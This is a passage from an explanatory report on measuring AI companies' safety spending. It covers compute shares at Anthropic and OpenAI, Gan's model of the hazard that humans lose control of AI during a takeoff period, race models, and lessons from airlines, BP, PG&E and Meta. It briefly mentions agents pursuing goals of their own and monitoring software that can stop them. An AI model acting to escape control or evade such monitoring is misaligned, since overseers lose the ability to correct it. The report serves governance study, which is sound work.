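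Anthropic called its numbers a snapshot and said it would expect them to change if companies coordinated on slowing development. One week of data can't show a trend, and the 6 percent could easily have been 4 or 9 percent in a week when a large training run started or finished. Soni reports that the company will publish the measures regularly, and a few more measurements by the same method would make the first one much more informative.

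Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of its research compute, while the estimate of 1 to 2 percent for OpenAI's Superalignment team is a share of all compute, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Tom's Hardware puts research at roughly two thirds of Anthropic's total compute. If the July week was typical, safety research used about 4 percent of that total.

So 4 percent is the fairer number to compare with OpenAI's 1 to 2 percent, though it still covers a whole company's safety research in 2026, while OpenAI's figure covers a single team two or three years earlier. Adding Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI to the comparison would first require knowing what total each company's percentage is calculated from and whether the company counts dual-purpose work as safety.

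### What the prospectus adds

The share of compute a company devotes to safety does not show how much money it spends on safety. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research. A prospectus is the document in which a company describes its business and finances before selling shares to the public. The draft described safety efforts as "resource-intensive" and said that the company must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. It also said that the returns on safety investments are unclear.

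The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. Anthropic could have added a safety figure to it, but Tom's Hardware's account of the filing suggests that safety has no line of its own among the main costs, which it lists as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research would presumably fall under research and development, while filters that run on customers' conversations might fall under the cost of serving them. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so outsiders have no separate safety cost to examine.

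As a rough estimate, six percent of the $5.93 billion or more that went to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 is about $360 million, or $14 million a week. This treats a July week as typical of the previous six months and counts "internal use" as research, so it could be off by a good deal. It also covers only compute.

A measure based only on compute would leave out 42 percent of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. The Indian Express reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, out of a total of $12.65 billion. The remaining $5.3 billion includes the salaries of safety researchers, but also a lot of spending unrelated to research.

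### Counting people as well as chips

A hypothetical budget shows how much the counting method can matter. Suppose a company spends $5 billion on research compute, 6 percent of it for safety. It spends another $1 billion on research staff, and a quarter of their time goes to safety. It also pays $50 million to outside red-teamers.

| Research spending | Total | Safety part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | $5,000 million | $300 million |
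| Staff | $1,000 million | $250 million |
| Outside red-teamers | $50 million | $50 million |
| All research | $6,050 million | $600 million |

The safety share is 6 percent of compute but 10 percent of the research budget. The compute share can also be the larger of the two, as it would be at a company that gave three safety researchers a huge allocation of chips. That company would have hardly anyone to use the chips well.

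Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, include both kinds of measure in a list of metrics for tracking how far AI is automating AI research. They rate one of the metrics, compute distribution (how a company divides its compute among different uses), as relatively straightforward for companies to track. They also think that outsiders could begin to estimate it from public sources, and that governments could collect it confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

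Companies have the records needed to count safety's share of compute, because they already have to decide who gets which chips. Outsiders can use company accounts to estimate the split between research and customers, as Tom's Hardware did, but not the safety share within research. Industry totals would hide differences between companies. If three companies of equal size gave safety 1, 5 and 12 percent of their research compute, the government would publish an average of 6 percent, and readers couldn't tell that one company gave only 1 percent.

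Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how companies distribute compute, mainly as a sign of how much research AI systems are doing. Their list of metrics for whether safety research is keeping up with capability research includes the number of researchers but not compute distribution. They also suggest recording how researchers spend their time, using software built by outside organisations. This takes somewhat more effort than counting chips, but it would include part-time safety work, such as an engineer's one day a week on red-teaming. They warn that no single metric is reliable by itself. Headcount, for example, doesn't show whether researchers have any compute.

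Automation makes the compute share harder to interpret over time. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. When a safety team gives an agent a task that a person used to do, the cost moves from payroll to the compute bill, so the team's compute use rises even if it does the same work. Capability teams are making the same change, so the safety share of compute could go up or down depending on which side automates faster. If a company also reported staff time, readers could see whether a rising compute share meant more safety work or only fewer people doing it.

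Ordinary accounting rules for research spending could help with several of these problems. American rules require companies to disclose their total research and development expense, but not to break it down by purpose. The total must include salaries, equipment, outside contractors and a reasonable part of shared costs, but not general administration unless it clearly relates to research. A safety budget could use the same list of costs, so that a company couldn't include part of its legal department one year and leave it out the next.

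The rules also exclude some activities from research, such as routine testing and quality control of products already in commercial production. By analogy, monitoring customers' conversations wouldn't count as safety research, although a company could report it separately as a safety cost. The OECD's Frascati Manual, the international guide to research statistics, counts staff in full-time equivalents, so five engineers who each spend one day a week on red-teaming would count as one full-time safety researcher.

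Accounting rules can be used to separate research from other business activities, but not to settle the much harder question of whether an experiment serves safety or capability. The most useful rule for this purpose may be the one that generally requires a company adopting a new accounting method to recalculate its earlier figures, so that readers can compare one year with another. Under a similar rule for safety spending, OpenAI could still have widened the scope of its pledge in 2024, but it would have had to publish the 2023 figure under the new definition too, and readers could have seen how much of any increase came from the definition.

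## Why might more safety spending fail to reduce risk?

Even an accurate safety share measures only what a company puts in. Extra spending lowers risk if it pays for work that would not have happened anyway, the work addresses a serious danger, and the company doesn't use the improvement to release something riskier.

There is a good case that more safety spending usually reduces risk. When managers refuse safety researchers' requests for chips, as OpenAI's reportedly did with the Superalignment team, experiments happen late or not at all, while capability research continues. There is also a little evidence that safety improves with compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites two studies in which results on some safety benchmarks rose steadily as compute grew, but notes that far less research exists on this than on how performance grows.

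### A model in which spending works

Gan turns the case for spending into equations. The model follows one company through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. Throughout, the company divides its compute among capability research (share x), safety research (share s) and customers (share i):

x + s + i = 1

In the reference case, which Gan calls "full speed", the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Total compute doubles every six months, so the amount of compute in a constant share doubles too.

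Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end:

speed of capability progress = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

φ(F) is how productive research is with the company's current model. It rises tenfold over the period because better models help to build their successors. Gan sets ε at one half, so halving the research share cuts the speed to 71 percent of its previous level. At full speed, the company reaches the end of the period in 18 months.

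Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which starts at zero:

monthly growth of S = σ × [½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 0.05)]

The productivity of safety research, σ, is 0.086 per month. At the reference safety share, half of the learning comes from studying models already in use, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

Knowledge then reduces the hazard, the monthly rate at which humans permanently lose control of AI if they haven't already:

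hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of each month spent with a model of capability F. The second is the danger of building each stronger model, which is the same however fast the company goes. Each additional 0.69 units of knowledge halves both. The total hazard over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent.

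Suppose a regulator shifts compute from customers to safety, raising the safety share to 14.8 percent for the whole period. Knowledge grows 36 percent faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 58 percent. It falls further, to 51 percent, if the company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduces the share to 5 percent by the time capability reaches the halfway point. Under either plan, customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the period. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the second plan lowers it to 14 percent. The second plan reduces the total hazard by about 49 percent at either starting probability.

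Early spending does so much better because most of the danger arrives late. At full speed, capability takes about 15 months to get halfway, and three quarters of the hazard falls in the remaining three months. If the company raised its safety share to 14.8 percent only for those last three months, Gan's equations would give a probability of about 73 percent, barely better than doing nothing. OpenAI's 2023 pledge allowed the company to deliver most of the compute at the end, so even full delivery could have reduced risk by much less than the total suggests.

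### What the 51 percent rests on

Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The most important number is σ, the productivity of safety research. The AI Futures Project judged that a more cautious regime would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, and chose σ so that the model also gave 40 percent. At that value, a 5 percent safety share halves the hazard about every eight months. This is a very strong claim about safety research, and it rests on a forecaster's judgment and Gan's reading of it, not on measurement. The fall from 75 to 51 percent follows from this claim, so it can't be evidence for the claim. Gan says that matching the judgment doesn't validate the model's assumptions about danger or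 about the returns to safety compute.

The result depends on how far we assume the pause would have lowered the probability. If the pause would have lowered it only to 50 percent, the best early-spending plan results in a probability of 58 percent. If the pause would have lowered it to 30 percent, the plan results in 43 percent.

Gan also runs a harsher test, which leaves the underlying dangers unchanged but cuts the productivity of safety research by three-quarters. This also makes existing safety work less protective, so the probability at full speed rises to 97.9 percent. Nearly tripling the company's safety compute, to a 14.5 percent share, lowers that probability by about one percentage point, to 96.8 percent.

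If safety research produced no new knowledge, giving it compute that would otherwise serve customers would leave the risk unchanged. Giving it compute from capability research would increase the risk, because the company would spend longer at each dangerous level of capability without gaining any protection.

The model also assumes that a regulator can see and enforce how the company uses its compute, and that the company has no aims of its own. These assumptions rule out two of the most plausible failures, in which the company relabels other work as safety work or releases riskier systems.

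### Old work under a new name

The easiest way for a company to raise its reported safety share is to count more of its existing work as safety. Suppose a company reports that safety has risen from 5 to 14.8 percent of its compute, but half of the increase is testing that its product teams were already doing. The real share is then 9.9 percent, and Gan's equations give a probability of catastrophe of about 65 percent instead of 58 percent. If the whole increase is relabelled work, the probability stays at 75 percent.

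A company can also fail the additionality test without relabelling anything. If it plans to sell AI agents to banks, it will have to test them thoroughly whether or not it has made a pledge, so the pledge didn't cause the testing, even though the testing is new and useful.

The records needed to tell these cases apart may not exist. Gan points out that Anthropic's one-week estimate of its safety share, 6 percent, relies on best-effort labels. There is no sign that Anthropic has relabelled work to look better. But if it promised now to double that share, outsiders would have only that one week as a baseline.

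Relabelling can be fair, since a company that counts its safety work carefully for the first time may find some it had missed. A pledge can also have an effect even when spending doesn't rise. Suppose a company spends 15 percent of its budget on safety and, under pressure from investors, would have cut this to 8 percent without a pledge. If a pledge holds it at 10 percent, the pledge has added 2 percentage points, although spending fell by 5 points from one year to the next. Last year's spending is therefore only a rough guide to how much a pledge adds.

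### Diminishing returns

Researchers usually try their most promising ideas first, and a team with plenty of chips may run short of people who know how to use them. Each addition to the safety budget then achieves less than the one before. The table shows this decline, calculated with Gan's equations, for a company that keeps capability research at 50 percent, takes the extra safety compute from what it uses to serve customers, and holds the shares constant.

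| Safety share | Speed of learning | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 1.00 | 75 percent |
| 10 percent | 1.21 | 65 percent |
| 15 percent | 1.37 | 57 percent |
| 20 percent | 1.50 | 51 percent |

The first five extra points of compute lower the probability by ten points, the next five by eight and the next five by six. Gan finds the same pattern when the company spends early. A plan under which customers lose 11.5 percent of their services lowers the probability by 24 points. Tripling that loss lowers the probability by another 15 points, and then doubling the loss lowers it by only 6 more.

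The square root in the learning equation is an assumption, and real returns may fall faster or slower. They may even rise at first. An experiment on a company's largest model might need a thousand chips for a month, and a team with half as many may get no result. This may be why a lack of compute reportedly held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas.

Diminishing returns are a better argument against raising a safety share from 40 to 50 percent than from 5 to 10 percent. If Anthropic's 6 percent is even roughly typical, companies are still in the range where returns are highest in the model.

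### Protection against the wrong danger

A company can do excellent work on a minor risk and barely reduce the total risk. Suppose its models carry an 18 percent chance of a catastrophe through loss of control and a separate 2 percent chance of one through deliberate misuse. The chance of at least one is 19.6 percent. Halving the misuse risk would lower that total to 18.8 percent, while halving the loss-of-control risk would lower it to 10.8 percent. In either case, the company could truthfully report that it had halved a catastrophic risk.

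Companies have some reason to choose the wrong safety work. They can publish a misuse filter's detection rate, and customers notice when a chatbot insults them. Progress on controlling systems that don't exist yet is much harder to demonstrate or sell. Even good work on today's models may not carry over to stronger ones, a risk OpenAI took when it widened its 20 percent pledge from superintelligence to safety across the company. In one variant of Gan's model, knowledge gained at the start of the takeoff period has lost half its protective value by the end. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.5 percent then lowers the probability of catastrophe from 87 to 77 percent, a fall of 10 points, compared with 17 in the standard version.

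On the other hand, nobody knows how large each risk is, so spreading the money across them is reasonable. Researchers also have to experiment on the models they have. And some work helps against several dangers. For example, software that monitors an AI agent and can stop it is useful whether the agent is following a criminal's instructions or pursuing a goal of its own.

### Safety work that speeds up capability

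Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes the model both better behaved and easier to sell. Safety spending on methods like this may speed up the development of more powerful systems.

Gan tests this by assuming that each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. In the capability equation, x becomes x + 0.2s, scaled so that the reference case still takes 18 months. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.5 percent then speeds up capability progress by about 2 percent and ends the takeoff period about six days early. The probability of catastrophe is 58.7 percent, compared with 58.1 percent without the spillover. Even if safety compute advanced capability as much as capability research does, the same equations would give about 61 percent, still far below 75 percent.

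The larger effect in Gan's results is a missed opportunity to move more compute to safety. Spillover brings customers better models sooner, so they lose less when safety research takes their compute. A regulator who knew this could do this with the same overall loss to customers and reach about 53 percent.

These results are reassuring only if the safety part of the work succeeds. If the extra compute produced no safety knowledge and advanced capability at the full rate, the probability would rise from 75 to about 77 percent. The extra compute lowers the probability only from 98.6 to 98.1 percent in Gan's worst combination, in which safety research is unproductive, its results carry over poorly to stronger models, and it advances capability. The model also includes only one company and has a fixed endpoint, so it leaves out the possibility that published safety methods help a less careful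 rival catch up.

Dual-purpose work may also reduce risk, because developers are more likely to adopt a safe design if it sacrifices little speed or quality. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a broad research plan for very capable AI, recommends improving the performance of safe designs. It notes that some design choices, such as having models reason in text people can read, might improve both safety and performance. Developers would need to compare these models with models that don't reason this way, on realistic tasks, and measure both the gain in safety and any loss in performance. If researchers removed most of that loss, their work would look like capability research in the accounts, but it could be the reason a company kept the safer design.

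### Safer models, riskier releases

People sometimes respond to better protection by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. Suppose an AI agent causes one serious accident per million tasks, and its developer is willing to accept ten accidents a month, so it limits the agent to 10 million tasks a month. A new safeguard then halves the accident rate per task. If the developer responds by allowing 20 million tasks a month, there are still ten accidents. If the developer becomes overconfident and allows 30 million, there are 15.

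According to Gan, Anthropic's registration statement says the company has delayed releases and limited early access so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities. This policy is responsible, but it also means that better safeguards bring releases forward.

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether safety breakthroughs will always lead to safer AI systems. Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, describes a case in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* where the systems companies deploy several years after a breakthrough are just as risky as those before it. This can happen when companies use the breakthrough to compete on performance.

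Jensen and colleagues give a fuller model of such a race. Each company buys compute and splits it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

odds of avoiding disaster = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

A company's chance of winning the race equals its share of the companies' combined performance. In the main version of the model, any company can cause a disaster that harms all of them. A and B measure how productive compute is, and α and β measure how quickly results grow as compute increases. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

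A company that pledges a fixed share of its compute to safety could therefore keep its pledge, double its safety spending and still become more dangerous. Suppose α and β are both one half, and the company doubles its total compute while keeping its safety share the same. If θ is 1.5, its odds of avoiding disaster fall by 16 percent, which would lower an 80 percent chance of avoiding one to 77 percent. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling would raise that chance from 80 to 83 percent. With θ at 1.5, a company that doubled its performance compute would need 2.8 times as much safety compute to stay equally safe, so a safety share of 6 percent would have to rise to about 8.3 percent.

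Jensen and colleagues also consider the effect of giving one company cheaper compute. A large enough subsidy makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner can be careful without falling behind. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely, because the company uses some of it to race harder. This can happen even when the company is somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals, so a donor who wants safer AI should pay specifically for safety work rather than add to a favoured company's general budget.

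Competition matters in the other models too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose risk depends on how far the leader's capability exceeds a steadily rising safety threshold. Firms that stay exactly at the threshold face no risk. If better research made the threshold rise faster, they could speed up without adding risk, so the only benefit would be faster progress. But according to the summary of these results in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), firms can keep racing for ever when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. A safeguard that makes disaster less likely could therefore lead two cautious firms to race.

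Rivals don't always respond this way. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models races between states. In the model, when the two sides are only moderately hostile, the trailing state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. Volunteers in a game are a weak guide to company boards, but if boards behave similarly, a trailing company would be the most likely to use a safety improvement to release earlier.

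None of these models shows how much of a safety gain companies give up. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the answer depends heavily on θ, which nobody has measured for frontier AI. θ could be low, or even negative, in markets where only safe products sell. They give the example of self-driving cars, since few people will buy one that crashes. *Information in Risky Technology Races*, a summary of related work, cautions against relying too much on any one race model, including its own. Even when companies use up the whole gain, the public gets something in return. In the agent example, people had twice as many tasks done with the same number of accidents.

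### Paying for something that may not work

Safety spending could be worthwhile even if it often fails. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates how much a society should spend, using the value that American agencies already put on a life. That value is about $10 million, or 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

The model has a single risk of human extinction at the end of a period, ten years in the main case:

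remaining risk = (1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × e^(−αx)

Here δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that money could remove, x is spending and α is how well the spending works. (Jones's φ is unrelated to Gan's.) Jones starts with a risk of 1 percent, half of it removable, and assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If each life is valued at $10 million, the people alive today would gain more than they paid. Jones places no value on future generations in this calculation.

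Jones then draws the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. The zeros come from runs where the risk is tiny or the spending hardly works. In the main case, for example, making the spending five times less effective reduces the best amount to zero.

Jones asks how much society should give up, while Gan sets a limit on what customers can lose and asks how best to use it. Jones supports very large spending even when the risk is 1 percent over a decade, so the case for spending doesn't depend on Gan's 75 percent. But both assume a relationship between spending and risk. Jones also models society's total spending, without companies that relabel old work or race one another, so the 15.8 percent is not a target for a company's budget.

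Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that even if the probability of doom is only 1 percent, society should pay at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid it. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications deal with it. But the 10 percent is what society should pay to remove the danger completely, so it supports a larger safety budget only to the extent that the budget can remove the danger. Jones's approach is better here because it allows for spending that mostly fails.

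Jones gave every effectiveness between 0 and 99 percent the same weight in his runs because nobody knows the real value. A different range would have produced a different share of zeros, so the runs don't mean there is a one in three chance that safety spending is worthless.

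## What do other industries show about safety spending and harm?

Nobody has measured how much harm a dollar of AI safety spending prevents, but some older industries have records long enough to compare money with results. Airlines, oil refining, electricity supply and social media are the most useful comparisons. Their records suggest that financial pressure can make a company less safe, and that a company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a safety programme that does little.

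### Airlines and their profits

An airline that is short of money might put off maintenance, hire less experienced crews or keep old aircraft longer. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) tested whether airlines have more accidents after less profitable years. She followed 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986, many for only part of that time. She had no adequate data on what the airlines spent on safety, so she used their operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses.

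Accidents are so rare that even a careful airline can have a bad year by chance. Rose therefore estimated each airline's underlying accident rate:

expected accidents = departures × e^(b × last year's margin + other factors)

A negative b means more profitable airlines have fewer accidents. The other factors include the average length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, and the year, because flying became much safer over the period. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident can reduce profits in the year it happens.

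Rose estimated b at −0.97, which means that an airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) would have about 7 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2.0 to just above zero. But the effect was larger and more precisely estimated when she compared each airline only with itself in other years, so the pattern is unlikely to come from some airlines having good managers who both make money and prevent accidents.

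The effect seems to come mostly from smaller airlines. When each airline is compared with itself, a margin 5 points higher would mean about 13 percent fewer accidents at airlines with under 75,000 departures a year. Rose found no clear effect at the six largest airlines, but the accident data were too limited to prove that the effect differed by size. She suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that they may be able to borrow more easily when profits fall.

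Rose also studied incidents, which are hazards that cause no death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Airlines had 87 incidents per million departures in the 1980s, compared with 3 accidents, so incident data should give more precise results. Each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but at large airlines reported incidents rose with profits.

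That could mean that the richer large airlines were more dangerous, or that they reported more of what went wrong. Rose couldn't tell which, and her figures for international flights show that incident reports can be very misleading. These flights had about 35 percent more accidents than domestic flights, but only 1 to 5 percent as many reported incidents. Rose thinks at least part of that gap probably comes from airlines failing to report incidents abroad.

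Later research found a more complicated link between profits and safety. Madsen studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that they were safest when they did either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to Brigham Young University. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal went with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. This may be because managers close to a target are tempted to spend less on safety to reach it, though Madsen doubted that they do this consciously.

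Rose's model assumed that accidents could only rise or only fall as profits increased, so it couldn't have found this pattern. The two studies also cover different airlines and mostly different years. If Madsen is right, a struggling airline can be safer than one just short of its profit target, which doesn't fit the idea that richer companies are safer. Both studies support the view that financial pressure affects safety, but they don't estimate the return on safety spending because they look at the effect of profits instead.

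### BP's falling injury rate

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found safety deficiencies at all levels of the company. It also criticised BP for cutting costs while much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair. The company had targeted budget cuts of 25 percent in 1999 and again in 2005.

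An 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reviewed safety at BP's five American refineries. In *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007) concluded that BP had greatly reduced personal injuries but had neglected process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous materials. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel said that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe too.

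It is easy to mistake a drop in injuries for a drop in the risk of an explosion, because explosions are too rare to track by counting them. Suppose a refinery cuts its falls, burns and other injuries from 40 to 20 a year. Meanwhile, its managers put off repairs, and the yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50. The expected number of deaths from explosions rises from 0.075 to 0.3 a year. But even at the higher risk, the refinery has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without an explosion, and throughout that time its managers could truthfully report that they had halved injuries.

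Investigators tend to find failings after an explosion, and they might have found similar ones at a refinery that never exploded. The panel partly answered this objection by finding serious deficiencies at all five BP refineries, including the four that had had no such disaster. Its findings don't show that BP was worse than other oil companies, because it reviewed only BP.

BP also paid for the panel, but it had set the panel up at the Board's urging. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt called the panel's work thorough and independent. The Board asked BP to improve its incident reporting, adopt new safety indicators and appoint a director with expertise in process safety.

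These recommendations didn't prevent another disaster in April 2010, when an explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Visiting managers were on board that day, partly to mark seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. Drilling is a different business from refining, so the explosion doesn't show whether BP's refineries improved. But a good injury record was again a poor indicator of the risk of an explosion.

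### Risk reduced per dollar in California

California goes further than most places in asking companies what their safety spending achieves. Electrical equipment has started some of California's most destructive wildfires, and the state's three largest investor-owned electricity companies spend about $9 billion a year to prevent more. One of them, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), filed for bankruptcy in 2019 with $30 billion in wildfire liabilities.

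The state's utilities regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), sets out the calculation that companies must make. In the CPUC's *Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework*, the steps are:

risk = likelihood of the event × its consequences in dollars

benefit-cost ratio = (risk before the measure − risk after it) ÷ cost of the measure

The companies must do this separately for groups of similar equipment, because the same measure can be worth a lot on one power line and very little on another. They then rank the measures by their ratios. They don't have to choose the top-ranked measures, but they must explain their choices. Until a December 2022 decision, the companies used abstract risk scores instead of dollars and called the result "risk spend efficiency".

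PG&E is a good test case because it has tried several ways of preventing fires on the same network. Its "enhanced vegetation management" removes all vegetation within twelve feet of a line, where the law requires four. Its "fast-trip" settings make existing equipment more sensitive on days of high fire risk, so the power goes off quickly if a branch touches a line.

Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, estimated how well each measure works. They first trained a model on fires from 2015 to 2019 to predict each line's daily chance of starting one. Then they compared lines that had received the extra tree clearing with lines at the same predicted risk that had received little or none. This comparison was possible only because PG&E had not consistently cleared the riskiest lines first. PG&E used the fast-trip settings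 on all its high-risk lines from 2022, so the researchers estimated the settings' effect by comparing high-risk days before and after the change.

Tree clearing reduced the number of vegetation-caused fires on high-risk days by 48 percent (confidence interval 3 to 73 percent), and fast-trip settings reduced it by 82 percent (67 to 90 percent). Warner and colleagues estimate that there would have been 4.5 times as many of these fires in 2022 and 2023 without any of PG&E's measures. The fast-trip settings account for about 80 percent of the reduction.

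To work through the CPUC's formula with these results, suppose that 100 miles of line have a 2 percent chance each year of starting a fire that does $500 million of damage. The risk is then 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million a year. Warner and colleagues put the cost of tree clearing at about $250,000 a mile and assume that the benefit falls steadily to zero over ten years as the trees grow back.

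Fast-trip settings cost PG&E about $150 million in 2022. They also caused about six million customer-hours of power cuts, which would amount to about $83 million at the researchers' central values. Across 25,000 miles of high-risk line, the two costs together come to about $9,300 a mile each year.

| Over ten years, for 100 miles of line | Tree clearing | Fast-trip settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average reduction in risk | 24 percent | 82 percent |
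| Value of the reduction | $24 million | $82 million |
| Cost, including power cuts | $25 million | $9.3 million |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 0.96 | 8.8 |

On these figures, a dollar spent on fast-trip settings prevents about nine times as much damage as a dollar spent on tree clearing. The fire risk is invented, but a different risk would change both ratios in the same proportion. Fast-trip settings would still rank higher if their effectiveness were at the bottom of its confidence interval, with a ratio of about 7.2, and tree clearing's were at the top, with a ratio of about 1.5.

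The calculation leaves out discounting, which the CPUC requires, but including it would lower the first ratio only slightly and leave the second unchanged. The calculation also assumes that all of the risk comes from vegetation on high-risk days. The cost of a rare, enormous fire is a harder problem. The Camp Fire of 2018 accounts for two thirds of the buildings that burned in fires started by PG&E's equipment between 2015 and 2023, so the number of fires is much easier to estimate than the damage they do. The CPUC has since recommended a particular statistical method for modelling extreme fires (CPUC, 2025).

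### What PG&E's tree budget bought

PG&E lost control of its spending on tree clearing. In 2021 the regulator authorised $351 million and the company spent $770 million, according to *Prepared Testimony of Eric Borden* (2023). Borden was testifying for a consumer group that wanted the regulator to stop PG&E from charging customers for the excess, so he had reason to make the programme look bad. But most of his figures come from PG&E's own records.

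As late as November 2021, PG&E's managers expected to spend $536 million. Then the company hurried to reach its yearly target for miles cleared, partly by paying contractors by the hour. Executive bonuses depended in part on a measure called "Enhanced Vegetation Management Effectiveness", which counted the miles PG&E had cleared, regardless of whether there were fewer fires.

PG&E reported that 98 percent of the work was on the riskiest 20 percent of its lines. It ranked 3,233 sections of line by risk and counted the top 647 as the riskiest 20 percent. But the top 30 sections alone held a fifth of the total risk, and only 31 percent of the work was on them.

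Borden treats this as evidence of poor targeting, which seems too harsh. PG&E had already cleared part of those 30 sections, so they could have made up at most 41 percent of the year's work. His table shows that about 81 percent of the work was on the riskiest lines, which held 40 percent of the risk but made up only 9 percent of the miles. PG&E exaggerated how well it chose its lines, but it still concentrated on dangerous ones.

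A better explanation for the poor results is that PG&E removed many trees that were never likely to cause a fire. Between June 2014 and 2018, healthy trees fell onto its lines in high-risk areas about ten times a year, but in 2021 the company removed 278,336 trees. When it analysed the programme in 2022, it found no statistically significant effect on fires, power cuts or falling trees.

That doesn't contradict Warner and colleagues' estimate of 48 percent, because their confidence interval starts at 3 percent, and a weaker analysis could easily miss an effect that small. Borden also points out that fires started by vegetation rose by 47 percent between 2018 and 2021, after adjustment for dangerous weather. This is weak evidence against the programme, because PG&E spent 61 percent of the 2021 money in the last three months of the year, too late to prevent fires in the preceding months.

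The Hill reports that PG&E moved away from the programme after spending more than $2 billion on it. PG&E's *2025 WMP Annual Implementation Report* counts 57 reportable fires in high-risk areas in 2025, about 58 percent fewer than in the three years before the company fully adopted fast-trip settings. This reduction is smaller than the 82 percent above, but it covers fires from every cause and on every day of the year.

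Fast-trip settings, the cheaper measure, can cut power to people who rely on medical equipment at home and put them in danger. In 2024 the state's wildfire safety office told PG&E to evaluate how the settings affect safety (Energy Safety, 2024). The settings also leave about 18 percent of the wildfire risk in place, while burying a line removes almost all of it, at around $3 million a mile. PG&E earns a regulated return on the money it invests in equipment, so it has a reason to prefer burying lines even where changing the settings would work nearly as well.

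Regulators still check whether companies did the work they promised. Energy Safety (2026) audited PG&E's vegetation work for 2024 and found that the company had completed 12 of its 13 initiatives. Such checks are useful because a safety measure can't work if nobody carries it out. Cal Advocates, the state's official consumer advocate for utilities, quotes a claim that unspent safety money may have contributed to accidents, including a fatal PG&E gas pipeline explosion at San Bruno in 2010. But PG&E could have passed a similar audit in 2021, when it cleared more miles than it had promised.

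### Meta's spending and its prevalence figures

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published both a spending total and a measure of harm. In 2021 it said it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and would spend more than $5 billion that year. That was about 4 percent of its revenue for the year. As with the AI pledges, "safety and security" covers very different work, from removing violent posts to stopping hackers.

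Meta measures harm by prevalence, the share of views that contain content its rules forbid. Staff check what people saw in a sample of views. Prevalence is more informative than the number of posts Meta removes, which can rise because its filters have improved or because users are posting more harmful material. The prevalence of hate speech on Facebook fell from 10 or 11 views in every 10,000 in late 2020 to about 3 a year later.

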